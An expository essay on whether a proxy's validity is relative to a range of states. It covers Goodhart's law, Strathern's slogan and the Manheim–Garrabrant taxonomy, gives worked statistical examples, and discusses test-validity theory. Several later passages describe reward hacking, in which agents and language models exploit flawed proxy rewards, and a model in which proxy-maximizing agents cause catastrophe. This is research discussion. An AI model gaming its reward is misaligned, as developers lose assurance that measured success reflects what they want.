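# Whether a proxy is valid only over the range of states where it was checked

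## Proxies, targets and two ways a proxy can fail

A proxy is a quantity that people measure or optimize in place of a goal, called the target, that is hard to measure. Exam scores are a proxy for learning, and a publication record is a proxy for the quality of a researcher's work. People use proxies mostly because the target cannot be observed soon enough or is too expensive to observe. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before accepting it, but nobody has that information in time. A faculty committee that judges candidates by their publications therefore lacks it too.

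Proxies often fail, and people describe the failures in two ways. Sometimes they say the proxy worked until somebody relied on it too heavily, and sometimes that it measured the wrong thing from the start. People disagree about whether these are two kinds of failure or one kind noticed at different times.

A scout looking for good basketball players can measure only their height, so height is the proxy and playing ability is the target. Each person the scout might measure is a state, meaning one way things could be, with one value for the proxy and one for the target. In other cases, a state might be a whole economy or one program that a language model has written. A distribution over states describes how often each state occurs, and it differs between a school gym and a professional training camp.

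Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together across a distribution. It is near 1 when they rise together almost in a straight line and near 0 when they have little or no linear relationship. Because it describes a distribution, it can change when the population changes. Height and basketball ability may correlate well among all the adults in a town but only weakly among professionals, who are nearly all tall, even if height affects ability in the same way in both groups.

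Optimization pressure is how hard someone selects or changes states to raise the proxy's value. A scout who keeps the tallest tenth of the town applies some pressure, and a scout who searches the country for its tallest adult applies far more. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) models pressure by keeping only the top share of candidates by proxy score and shrinking that share toward zero. The effect depends on the tails of two distributions, the target's values and the gaps between proxy and target. If very large target values are more common than very large gaps, harder selection keeps raising the target's expected value. As large gaps become relatively more common, selection first stops helping and then lowers the target's expected value. Pressure therefore does not ruin every proxy, but a positive correlation in some reference distribution is only limited evidence that maximizing the proxy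 will maximize the target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about the design of AI systems.

This section uses four terms for ranges of states. The ordinary range is the people who come to the gym before anyone recruits by height. The reached range is the people who come, or whom the scout seeks out, once players are recruited by height. The checked range is the people whose height and play the scout has compared, along with how often each sort of person occurred among them. The tracking range is the people among whom height tracks ability, whether or not anyone has checked.

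### Goodhart's sentence and the slogan

In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to target the quantity of money as a proxy. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had been most stably related to nominal incomes, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 could account for part of this, but the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen.

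At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart offered a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it ...". In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018), he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, illustrates the law with wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June, and births a year or so later. The link is genuine, but a government that restricted ring sales to reduce births would find that couples married without rings or had children without marrying. Steele notes that spurious regularities are also worth worrying about, but that the law concerns genuine ones that depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

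The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper *'Improving ratings'*, which is about the auditing of British universities. Her "target" is the proxy, the number people aim at, and not the goal behind it.

Goodhart described how a regularity between two quantities tends to behave, whereas Strathern's wording mentions only one quantity and drops the hedge. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, thinks this loses a lot, and his counterexamples are good. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections remains a good measure of progress against smallpox, however hard a health service tries to reduce it. Both cases refute Strathern's slogan, taken literally, but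 not Goodhart's sentence, because neither involves a second, hidden quantity that the measure could drift away from.

Both versions imply that the proxy worked at first, because a regularity must hold before it can collapse and a measure must be good before it can stop being good.

### Four mechanisms

The collapse can have more than one cause. *Building less-flawed metrics* contrasts Goodhart, who saw inferences about a system break down when the rules changed, with the social scientist Donald Campbell, who saw people exploit the metrics used to judge them. Scott Garrabrant's 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy* proposed at least four mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) worked out more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They define a Goodhart effect as a case in which "optimization causes a collapse of the statistical relationship" between a goal and its proxy. They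 add that their categories do not match what Goodhart and the others originally discussed, since nobody had formalized those ideas.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of the four and the only one that nobody can avoid. Anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the target. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise. If the goal and the noise are independent and follow normal curves with the same spread, a candidate who is 4 points above average on the proxy will typically be only 2 points above average on the goal, with noise accounting for the other 2. The highest scorer is still the best choice, but will probably do less well on the goal than the score suggests. This may explain some of the trouble with the monetary targets, because a central bank that picks the measure with the most stable past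 is partly selecting for luck.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not raise the target. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that taller people tend to be better at basketball, and starts practicing basketball. The restriction on wedding rings is another example.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. Aspiring professionals who know that scouts like height might simply lie about theirs.

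Extremal Goodhart matters most for the dispute because, by definition, it involves leaving the range where the correlation was observed. States in which the proxy takes an extreme value may be very different from the ordinary states in that range. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet, yet a line fitted to the heights and abilities of ordinary basketball players would predict that he was a superb player.

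Garrabrant also gives a mathematical version. The proxy and the target are correlated and normally distributed, each with an average of zero, and only points inside a large circle around the average are possible. Someone draws a number of points and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. At first, drawing more points raises both the proxy and the target value of the chosen point. With enough points, though, the chosen point ends up close to the spot on the circle's edge where the proxy is largest and the target is back at its average. If the radius is 5, for example, the only possible point with a proxy value of 5 has a target value of 0. So few points lie near that edge that they barely affect the overall correlation, and someone who computed it from an ordinary sample would not notice the problem.

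Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two cases. In model insufficiency, the true relationship is the same everywhere, but people have learned a simplified form of it from a limited set of observations. For example, a curve can look like a straight line over a short stretch, and selection then moves to where the curvature matters. In a change in regime, the relationship itself differs beyond some boundary, so even someone who had learned it perfectly within that boundary would be wrong beyond it. In their examples, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can handle, and the relationship between wind speed and altitude changes above the atmospheric boundary layer.

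Two descriptions of extremal Goodhart differ in a small but important way. Garrabrant's post refers to the states in which the correlation "was observed", while Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe optimization as pushing "outside the range where the correlation exists". The first is the checked range and the second is the tracking range, and they coincide only if the checking happened to stop exactly where the relationship does. A scout who has never watched anyone over 6 feet 6 leaves the checked range on meeting a player of 6 feet 8, probably without harm. Demski and Garrabrant also warn that weak optimization may give no sign of the coming failure. They write that, roughly, regressional effects appear first as optimization gets stronger, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial ones.

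### The dispute

The h-index is a proxy that worked and then worked less well. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, analyzed millions of articles in four fields and found that its correlation with scientific awards had substantially declined. The decline went along with changes in authorship patterns, and dividing the credit for citations among a paper's authors lessened it. It is less clear whether this is a Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's strict sense, which requires that optimization be the cause. Researchers have a motive to raise their h-index because it affects hiring, promotion and funding, but authorship habits could have changed for other reasons.

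A proxy may never have worked at all. Suppose the scout used a written quiz on the rules of basketball as a test of playing ability. A lifelong spectator who cannot dribble could get full marks. The attribute that a measure ought to capture is its construct. Here the construct is playing ability, but the quiz measures knowledge of the rules, which is construct error. Height is a little different, because nobody who uses a tape measure believes that height *is* skill. The quiz can fail without anyone optimizing for it. If its scores never had any relationship to playing ability, there was no relationship to collapse, so the case falls outside Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, in which all four mechanisms start from an existing relationship.

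Now suppose the scout had tried the quiz in a school where only team members had ever read the rules. Scores would have agreed well with ability, and the scout would have reported a valid proxy that later broke when spectators began to take the quiz. A scout who tried the same quiz in the stands on match day would report that it had never been a good proxy.

On the range-relative view, "valid" always means "valid over a stated range of states", so the two scouts have found the same fact about the quiz and differ only in where they checked. On the separate-category view, the quiz measured knowledge of the rules in the school too, and changing the range does not turn a measure of one thing into a measure of another.

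Recent writing on machine learning gives some support to both views. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a benchmark is valid only so long as performance on it correlates with the capability it was built to detect, which is close to the range-relative view. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) separates external validity, whether a finding carries over to other settings, from construct validity, whether the question stays the same when a proxy replaces the real thing. It concedes that the line between them "can be blurry", since both concern some form of generalization. But its formal definition makes construct validity relative to a particular recipe for building a model, so validity is still tied to something like a range.

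One of the three questions that divide the two views is whether the starting range is given or chosen. If there is an ordinary range that doesn't depend on who is checking, then "it worked at first" is a fact about the proxy. If the person checking picks the range, then the verdicts of the scout in the school and the scout in the stands each depend partly on the range that scout chose.

Perfect agreement in the school might be evidence that the quiz measures playing ability, or it might mean only that nobody there knew the rules without being able to play.

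The two failures seem to need different repairs. A proxy that has left its tracking range seems to need less optimization pressure or new checks in the range it has reached, while one with construct error seems to need replacing. If the same repair worked for both, it would be hard to say why the distinction is useful.

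## The case that a proxy is valid only over a range of states

On the range-relative view, "this proxy is valid" is incomplete in the way that "Chicago is west" is. To complete it, a speaker has to name a proxy, a target, a range and a tolerance. The range is a set of states and how often each occurs. The tolerance is how much disagreement between proxy and target the speaker accepts. For example, a scout who calls height a valid proxy for playing ability might mean that the two correlate at 0.5 or better among the adults of one town.

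The tolerance matters because hardly any proxy agrees perfectly with its target. The psychologist Samuel Messick (1990) wrote in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none". The tolerance also depends on the measure of agreement. Reasonable measures include the correlation, the share of pairs that proxy and target rank the same way, and the largest gap between them, and a proxy can pass on one and fail on another.

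### One proxy, three reports

Suppose a player trains x hours a day, where x is between 0 and 10, and the player's fitness is x(10 − x). Fitness is 0 without training, rises to 25 at five hours and falls back to 0 at ten, when the player is exhausted. Hours are easy to log and fitness is hard to measure, so the coach uses hours as a proxy for fitness.

Three assistants each check, at a different club, whether training hours are a good proxy for fitness. At each club, players' hours are spread evenly across the range. At the first club, players train for 0 to 5 hours, the correlation between hours and fitness is about +0.97, and the assistant reports that the proxy is good. At the second, players train for 5 to 10 hours, the correlation is about −0.97, and the assistant reports that the proxy points the wrong way. At the third, players train for 0 to 10 hours, the correlation is 0, and the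 assistant reports that hours are useless as a proxy.

The correlations follow from u, a player's distance from five hours of training. Players who train 5 − u hours and players who train 5 + u hours have the same fitness, (5 − u)(5 + u), or 25 − u². Below five hours, the correlation between hours and fitness equals the correlation between u and u², because flipping both signs leaves a correlation unchanged. If u is spread evenly from 0 to a, its variance is a²/12, the variance of u² is 4a⁴/45, and their covariance is a³/12. The correlation is therefore √15/4, or about 0.97, whatever a is. Above five hours only one sign flips, so the correlation is about −0.97. At the third club, each player below five hours has a counterpart above it with the same fitness, so the correlation is zero.

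| Hours at the club | Correlation of hours with fitness | Average fitness | Fitness of whoever trains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | +0.97 | 16.7 | 25 |
| 5 to 10 | −0.97 | 16.7 | 0 |
| 0 to 10 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |
| 0 to 8 | +0.70 | 18.7 | 16 |

The three assistants measured the same two quantities and did the arithmetic correctly. They could still disagree about whether hours are a good proxy for fitness, because each one's answer is right for only one club.

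The last row shows a fourth club, where players train for up to 8 hours. The correlation there is +0.70, which many people would call good. But the player who trains most has a fitness of 16, which is below the club's average, so a coach who picked the player with the most hours would do worse on average than one who picked at random. A good correlation over a range therefore doesn't guarantee that a high proxy score indicates a high value of what the proxy stands for, even within that range. Anyone who states a tolerance has to choose a measure of agreement that suits how the proxy will be used.

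The same relationship between a proxy and its target can lead people to say either that the proxy worked and then broke or that it never worked. Suppose fitness rises with training hours only up to 5 hours (the tracking range). Players at an amateur club ordinarily train for up to 3 hours (the ordinary range), and an assistant has compared hours with fitness only among those who train for up to 2 (the checked range). The coach then starts to reward hours, and players push themselves to 9 (the reached range). Everyone at the club will say that the proxy worked and then broke. Now suppose the club is a boot camp with the same relationship between hours and fitness, but where people trained for 6 to 9 hours before anyone rewarded them for it. Everyone there will say that the proxy never worked.

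Strictly, hours have many tracking ranges, because the range depends on the tolerance chosen and the starting point. If hours and fitness must rank every pair of players the same way, hours track fitness from 0 to 5. If a correlation of at least 0.9 is enough, the range that starts at 0 runs to about 6.5 and includes a stretch where extra training lowers fitness. Tracking is also a property of a set of states, not of a single state. Someone who trains for 5.5 hours has a fitness of 24.75, so hours rank them correctly against people who train for up to 4 hours, whose fitness is at most 24. Hours rank the same person wrongly against someone who trains for 4.8 hours, whose fitness is 24.96.

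### How general the pattern is

The three reports don't depend on the formula's peculiar shape. If a proxy and its target rank one pair of states the same way and another pair in opposite ways, someone who checks only the first pair will find a correlation of +1, and someone who checks only the second will find −1.

When a proxy and its target both differ between two states, their correlation over those states is exactly +1 or −1, because a straight line fits any two points. If the states occur with frequencies p and 1 − p, and the proxy and target differ between them by ΔP and ΔT, the covariance is p(1 − p) × ΔP × ΔT. The standard deviations multiply to the same expression without its sign, so dividing the covariance by their product leaves only the sign. In the training example, players who train for 1 and 3 hours have a fitness of 9 and 21, which gives a correlation of +1. Players who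 train for 7 and 9 hours have a fitness of 21 and 9, which gives −1. A checker who includes both pairs can get any correlation between −1 and +1 by changing how often each pair occurs, because the correlation changes continuously with the weights, and equal weights give 0.

If a proxy ranks at least one pair of states correctly and at least one pair wrongly, it will look perfect when checked only on the first pair and perfectly reversed when checked only on the second. Very many proxies meet this condition, including terrible ones. For example, ranking basketball players by house number will put some pair of them in the right order. An objector can fairly reject a range that was picked by hand to get a desired answer, and might insist on one fixed beforehand, such as the states that a stated reference policy visits.

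Some proxies are exceptions because they never rank two states in the opposite order to the target. The covariance of a proxy and its target over a range is half the average, over two independent draws from that range, of the difference in the proxy times the difference in the target. If no pair disagrees, none of these products is negative, so the covariance cannot be negative over any range. For example, temperature in Fahrenheit is a positive linear rescaling of temperature in Celsius, so their correlation is exactly +1 over every range with at least two different temperatures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a positive rescaling also leaves the best option unchanged, so maximizing the proxy maximizes the target. The square of a positive number also ranks numbers correctly, but its correlation with the number can fall below 1, as u and u² showed.

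An imperfect proxy can also be safe to maximize. The same paper proves that if the proxy is within ε of the target for every available option, the option with the highest proxy value is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Suppose every score is within 2 points of the truth. The best option scores at most 2 points too low, the highest-scoring option scores at least as high, and its score is at most 2 points too high, so it is at most 4 points worse than the best option. The condition is demanding because it must hold for every option that optimization could find, and an error that is small on tested options may be much larger on others.

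Other proxies, at the opposite extreme, never rank a pair correctly. The negative of the target, for example, reverses every ranking. In golf a lower score is better, so if everyone played a single round in the same conditions, someone who took a high score as a sign of skill would be wrong about which of any two golfers had played better. A proxy with the same value in every state doesn't rank states at all, and its correlation with the target is undefined.

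These exceptions show that the range-relative view does not hold for every proxy. Some proxies are valid without qualification, as Fahrenheit is for Celsius over any range. A verdict of "never valid" also doesn't always depend on where the proxy was checked, since a golf score fails everywhere if higher scores are treated as better.

A defender could reply that the set of all states is itself a range, so even Fahrenheit is valid only over a range. This reply keeps the claim's wording but concedes the objection, because "valid over all states" is what "valid without qualification" meant. The defender would do better to weaken the claim. Because the target is hard to observe, people can rarely know that a proxy ranks unexamined states as the target does. They may have such a proxy, but they are not entitled to say so until they have grounds that cover those states. A formula provides those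 grounds for Fahrenheit, but for most proxies people have only a sample.

### How rare the exceptions are

In reinforcement learning, researchers train a system, called an agent, by giving it a numerical reward for what it does. The agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. The reward that designers write down is usually a proxy for what they want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward and a true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. This definition uses a set of policies where this report uses a range of states. A proxy is unhackable over the set if no such pair exists.

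Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. If the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom, at 1 point each, the proxy leaves out the kitchen but never ranks two cleaning plans in the wrong order. If the designer rewards only the attic, cleaning it earns 1 point and cleaning the other two rooms earns nothing, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

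The range also matters in this example. Suppose the robot's battery lasts for only one room, so it cannot clean both the bedroom and the kitchen. Among the remaining plans, rewarding only the attic never ranks a worse plan above a better one. At worst, it treats the bedroom and kitchen as worthless when they are worth as much as the attic. The reward is therefore unhackable with this battery, but the same reward would become hackable if the battery lasted longer.

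Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that contains at least two with different behavior, and any true reward, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't copy the true ranking. They prove this by gradually changing the true reward and stopping when some pair of policies becomes tied, just before their ranking would reverse.

The other result concerns sets of policies in which a designer can adjust any policy slightly in any direction, for instance by making each action a little more or less probable. In such a set, the only unhackable proxies are constant ones and ones that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. If we treat each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each situation, every non-constant reward has a direction of steepest increase that is the same at every point. If the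 proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, and the set allows that step because it allows small steps in every direction.

The training example has the same problem. Between 0 and 5 hours, the longer of two fixed amounts of training always gives higher fitness. But suppose a coach may also set a player's hours by tossing a coin each day, with 0 hours for heads and 5 for tails. The player then averages 2.5 hours and a fitness of 12.5, while a player who trains steadily for 2 hours has a fitness of 16. The coin toss gives more hours on average but less fitness, so hours become hackable even within the range where they tracked fitness for fixed amounts.

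This result counts against a simple version of the range-relative view, on which a bad proxy becomes a good one if people stay in the right region. In a set with room, a proxy that disagrees with the true reward anywhere also disagrees with it inside every region that has room of its own, however small. Skalse and colleagues show that keeping only the policies that come close to the best achievable reward doesn't help, because that set still has room. The range-relative view therefore needs its tolerance for mistakes. It can still hold that a proxy makes few or small mistakes in one region and many or large ones in another, but it can't guarantee a region without mistakes.

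Skalse and colleagues think their definition may be too strict. Under it, a single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never come across that pair. They suggest that later work should weight each pair by how likely it is to turn up. They also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed rewards by hand in nine settings and found that optimizing them led to hacking in five. Hackability is therefore a poor predictor of whether hacking will happen in a particular case.

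Limiting optimization pressure can also make an imperfect proxy useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) mathematically models agents that maximize a proxy reward, with one parameter for pressure that limits how far an agent's behavior may move from a random choice of policy. The paper proves that an agent with enough capability and an insufficiently detailed proxy brings about a catastrophe. But for any amount of information about the true reward, however small, some proxy carrying that amount improves outcomes if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. This guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, so a particular proxy may still fail.

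### The argument, premise by premise

The case that the two failures are really one has four premises:

1. A proxy agrees or disagrees with its target only over some range.
2. Apart from the exceptions, every proxy agrees with its target over some ranges and disagrees with it over others.
3. People check a proxy over only some of the states that can occur.
4. People say that a proxy "broke" if their check found agreement and later states did not show it, and that it was "never valid" if their check found no agreement.

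The conclusion is that one and the same proxy can earn either description, and that which one it earns depends on where somebody checked.

The claim that agreement is relative to a range is close to a truism when agreement means correlation. The more important question is whether validity is just agreement, and people who study educational tests have argued for decades about what validity is a property of. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), held that it is a property of what scores mean, not of the test itself, because scores depend on the test takers and the setting as well as on the questions. For him, whether that meaning carries over to other groups and settings is an empirical question that is never finally settled.

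His best example for the range-relative view is a history or science test that demands a lot of reading. If people interpret the score as knowledge of the subject, the reading demands make poor readers' scores too low. If people use the score only to predict performance in a job that takes both knowledge and reading, the same demands are relevant. The questions and scores are the same in both cases, but only the second use is sound.

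Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this into a procedure. People who rely on a test should write out the chain of inferences from a person's answers to the interpretation and then to the decision, and ask how plausible each link is. More ambitious claims need more support, so a claim that a test works for every applicant in a country needs more evidence than a claim about last year's applicants to one college. The 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association produced with two other professional bodies, calls it incorrect to use "the unqualified phrase 'the validity of the test'". According to the *Standards*, evidence that a mathematics test puts students in suitable courses does not show that a school may use it to judge teachers.

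This is the closest any established discipline comes to saying that no proxy is valid without qualification, but it is weaker support than it looks. Messick and Kane tie validity to an interpretation and a use, and a range of people and settings is only one part of that. Messick also lists two ways a test can miss its construct, by being too narrow or by picking up something extraneous, and he treats the extraneous part as a source of invalidity whenever it affects what people take the score to mean. A supporter of the separate-category view could therefore also cite him. Not all testing theorists agree with Messick. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, describes a rival camp that regards validity as a property of the instrument. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that Messick's tradition combines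 two incompatible questions, what a score means and whether a use of it is justified.

The two-pair result supports the claim that nearly every proxy agrees with its target over some ranges and disagrees over others. This support is weak, because the result applies even to an arbitrary proxy such as house numbers. The claim is more interesting for ranges that people actually encounter, but whether it holds there depends on the particular proxy and can't be settled by a theorem.

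Almost by the nature of proxies, people check them in only some of the states that can occur. A scout who had watched every candidate play would not need their heights. Checkers can also miss rare states inside the range they mean to cover, as happened near the edge of Garrabrant's circle. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, a paper on safety tests for language models, Reynolds (2026) asks evaluators to state where they expect a measured relation to recur. He claims only a narrow diagnostic use for his own 18 test items, and treats ranking companies or certifying a system as a new use that would need new evidence.

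Cases like Steele's wedding rings are a problem for the account of what people mean by "broke" and "never valid". Once the government restricts ring sales, the number sold may be one that statisticians have seen many times, but it no longer has its old relationship to births. It is odd to say that the proxy left its range when it has taken no new value. A defender of the range-relative view can reply that a state includes how the sales came about, and that nobody had checked a month of low sales under a restriction. This reply works, but it would work for any failure, because some difference between the new situation and the old one can always count as a new state. Saying that a proxy left its range therefore becomes less informative as the definition of a state gets broader.

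A proxy can be misspecified from the start and still track quality for part of training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how language models exploit flawed rewards, defines a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the ranking given by what developers actually want. By that definition, the flaw exists before training starts. According to the same survey, a high proxy reward goes along with genuine quality early in training and stops doing so once outputs move into unfamiliar regions. One developer could therefore say that the reward was wrong all along, and another that it worked and then broke, without disagreeing about any facts.

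### From the checked range to the tracking range

The argument so far is about what people say. It shows that the only difference between two reports can be where checking stopped. For the range-relative view to hold, the failures themselves must also be alike, and that still has to be shown.

Suppose the coach has a second proxy for fitness, a treadmill test that tracks fitness from 0 to 10 hours of training. Assistants check both proxies among players who train for up to 3 hours, and both do well. Players then push themselves to 9 hours, where the hours proxy is badly wrong and the treadmill test is still accurate. Both proxies were checked over the same range, so the difference comes from the ranges over which they track fitness, which checking does not change.

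The conclusion therefore needs restating. A proxy "breaks under pressure" when the ordinary range of states lies inside its tracking range but the range reached under pressure does not. It was "never valid" when the ordinary range was already outside the tracking range. Both are the same kind of failure, in which the proxy is used outside its tracking range. The difference between them no longer depends on the checker, except where the checker chooses what counts as ordinary.

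The restated version relies on a premise that the four above leave out, which is that once we know the ranges where a proxy tracks its target, nothing about its validity remains to be known. The best argument for this premise is that people use a proxy to choose between states or rank them, and every choice it gets right or wrong is among the states in some range. If two proxies rank all possible states alike, they would lead to the same decision whenever the decision depends on ranking, so it is hard to see what anybody would lose by calling them equally valid. But nobody has the complete ranking. People know only the checked range and must guess the rest, and a finite set of checks is consistent with many different patterns outside that range, as in the philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle about induction.

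*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward an agent receives as evidence of what its designer wants, to be interpreted in the setting the designer had in mind. Normally an agent treats the reward as the definition of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on maps of dirt and grass, but she forgets that lava exists. The method's key assumption is that the probability of a designer writing a given reward rises exponentially with how well the resulting behavior in the training environment serves her true objective. A parameter sets how competent designers are assumed to be.

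Given this assumption, the method uses Bayes' rule to infer which objectives Alice might have intended from the reward she wrote. On a map without lava, an objective that heavily penalizes lava and one that ignores it would lead the robot to do the same thing, so both remain likely whatever Alice wrote. The robot's planner then samples likely objectives and picks the route whose lowest score across them is highest. This route avoids lava whenever there is a reasonable way around it.

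They tested this in a small grid world. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, the test maps also had 5% lava, and they measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered lava. In one version, the reward left lava out. In another, two sensors agreed about all the training terrain but disagreed about lava, which looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. In harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each cell. The inferring robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, both when the reward left lava out and when the sensors disagreed. The method also worked with the raw measurements, though every method did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label each cell as dirt, grass or target before the robot planned its route.

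The experiment shows that the range a proxy was designed for is useful information, and that ignoring it does harm. But the experiment is a toy, and the method has two large advantages because it is given the exact environment the designer had in mind and can represent the true objective. Its main limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, is that a robot cautious about everything new will also avoid good things, such as a giant pot of gold. The method has to treat the limit of the checked range as the limit of where the proxy tracks the true objective. Lava and gold are equally far outside that range, so the robot avoids both, though it should avoid only the lava.

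Engineers and regulators also commonly state a range along with a proxy. A laboratory that calibrates a thermometer reports the temperatures at which it compared the instrument with a reference and how far apart the readings might be, in effect a range and a tolerance. In 1979 a committee of the Society for Computer Simulation defined validating a computer model as showing that it is accurate enough for its intended application within its "domain of applicability". Some models predict whether a chemical is toxic from its structure, in place of slower and costlier animal tests. In 2004 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles for these models that include a defined domain of applicability.

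For toxicity models, that domain usually describes the chemicals in the model's training data, so it is a checked range used in place of a tracking range. A prediction for a chemical outside it may well be right, but the model's developers have no evidence that it is. Teachers College, Columbia University's school of education, similarly warns that people who take a test out of its original context may not be able to claim "as much validity", or to claim it with as much certainty. Leaving the checked range is enough to reduce certainty, even if the test is still within its tracking range and has lost no validity.

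In addition to a domain of applicability, the OECD's principles require a defined endpoint, meaning the particular harmful effect that the model predicts. This separate requirement is harder to reconcile with the range-relative view. A model that predicts skin irritation has the wrong endpoint for a regulator who wants to know about cancer, however wide its domain is.

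## The case that measuring the wrong thing is a separate kind of failure

On the separate-category view, many proxies, including some that seemed to work for years, fail because they measure the wrong thing, as a toxicity model with the wrong endpoint does.

The clearest version of the view comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental attributes such as intelligence or mood. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and warmer air makes the mercury expand and rise in the tube.

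Unlike Messick and Kane, Borsboom and colleagues think a test either measures an attribute or doesn't, whatever people believe about the test or do with its scores. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, rejects much of their account but makes a similar distinction. He compares validity to true belief, and validation, which is collecting evidence that a test is valid, to justified belief. He thinks Messick defined validation rather than validity. The range over which a proxy tracks its target differs in the same way from the range over which it was checked.

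The condition that the attribute must exist is enough to rule out some measures. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) imagine putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of 0 would not mean that it had died. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) raises a similar concern about giving psychological questionnaires to language models. A model might agree with the statement that it worries about the future, but human anxiety presupposes a persistent self, among other things, and nobody has established that current models have one.

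An attribute can also turn out to be several attributes. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, gives the example of impaired concentration, which clinicians record as a symptom of mental disorders. Patients' accounts suggest that the term covers going blank, having intrusive thoughts and drifting off topic. If these have different causes and effects, a questionnaire about impaired concentration has no single target. The range-relative view is of little help in such cases, because it depends on comparing a proxy with its target over some range.

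This argument assumes that attributes exist apart from the tests for them. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (posted in 2017), contrasts that assumption with operationalism, which holds that "intelligence" means only the procedure that produces the score. For an operationalist, an intelligence test cannot measure the wrong thing, because whatever it measures is intelligence by definition. But operationalism poses little threat in a dispute about proxies, because anyone who calls a quantity a proxy already assumes a target apart from it.

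### Feet and reading

Children with bigger feet tend to read better because foot size and reading ability both increase with age, though neither causes the other. Among adults, whose feet have stopped growing, shoe size doesn't predict reading ability.

Suppose that with each year of age, children's reading scores rise by 10 points and their feet grow by 1 centimeter. Among children of exactly the same age, reading scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, foot length has a standard deviation of 1 centimeter, and the two are unrelated. At a school with ages spread evenly from 6 to 12, the variance of age is 6²/12, or 3. The variance of foot length is then 3 + 1 = 4, the variance of reading scores is 100 × 3 + 100 = 400, and their covariance is 10 × 3 = 30. The standard deviations are 2 and 20, so the correlation is 30 / (2 × 20) = 0.75, which many people would be happy with in a reading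 test.

The correlation between shoe size and reading depends only on the variance of the pupils' ages, V, and equals V/(V + 1). In a single year group V is 1/12, so the correlation is 1/13, or about 0.08. This fits the range-relative view, since shoe size tracks reading over the whole school but barely within one classroom.

Suppose the school picks half its pupils at random and gives them extra lessons, which raise their reading scores by 20 points, a full standard deviation at this school. A head teacher who used shoe size to judge the lessons would conclude that they had done nothing. But the correlation between shoe size and reading would fall only from 0.75 to 0.67, because the lessons add 100 to the variance of reading scores and don't change the covariance. Checking the correlation every term would therefore not show the head teacher that shoe size cannot detect better teaching.

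Eronen explains that such cases arise because a score can correlate strongly and reliably with an attribute that doesn't cause it. This happens if the score causes the attribute, if something else causes both, or if the two overlap in meaning. Only a common cause is a serious basis for measurement, and Eronen thinks it is a poor one, because the score stops following the attribute as soon as the attribute varies for some other reason. In this school, age is the common cause, and the lessons are the other reason the attribute varies. He considers a causal path from the attribute to the score necessary for valid measurement, but doesn't claim that it is sufficient.

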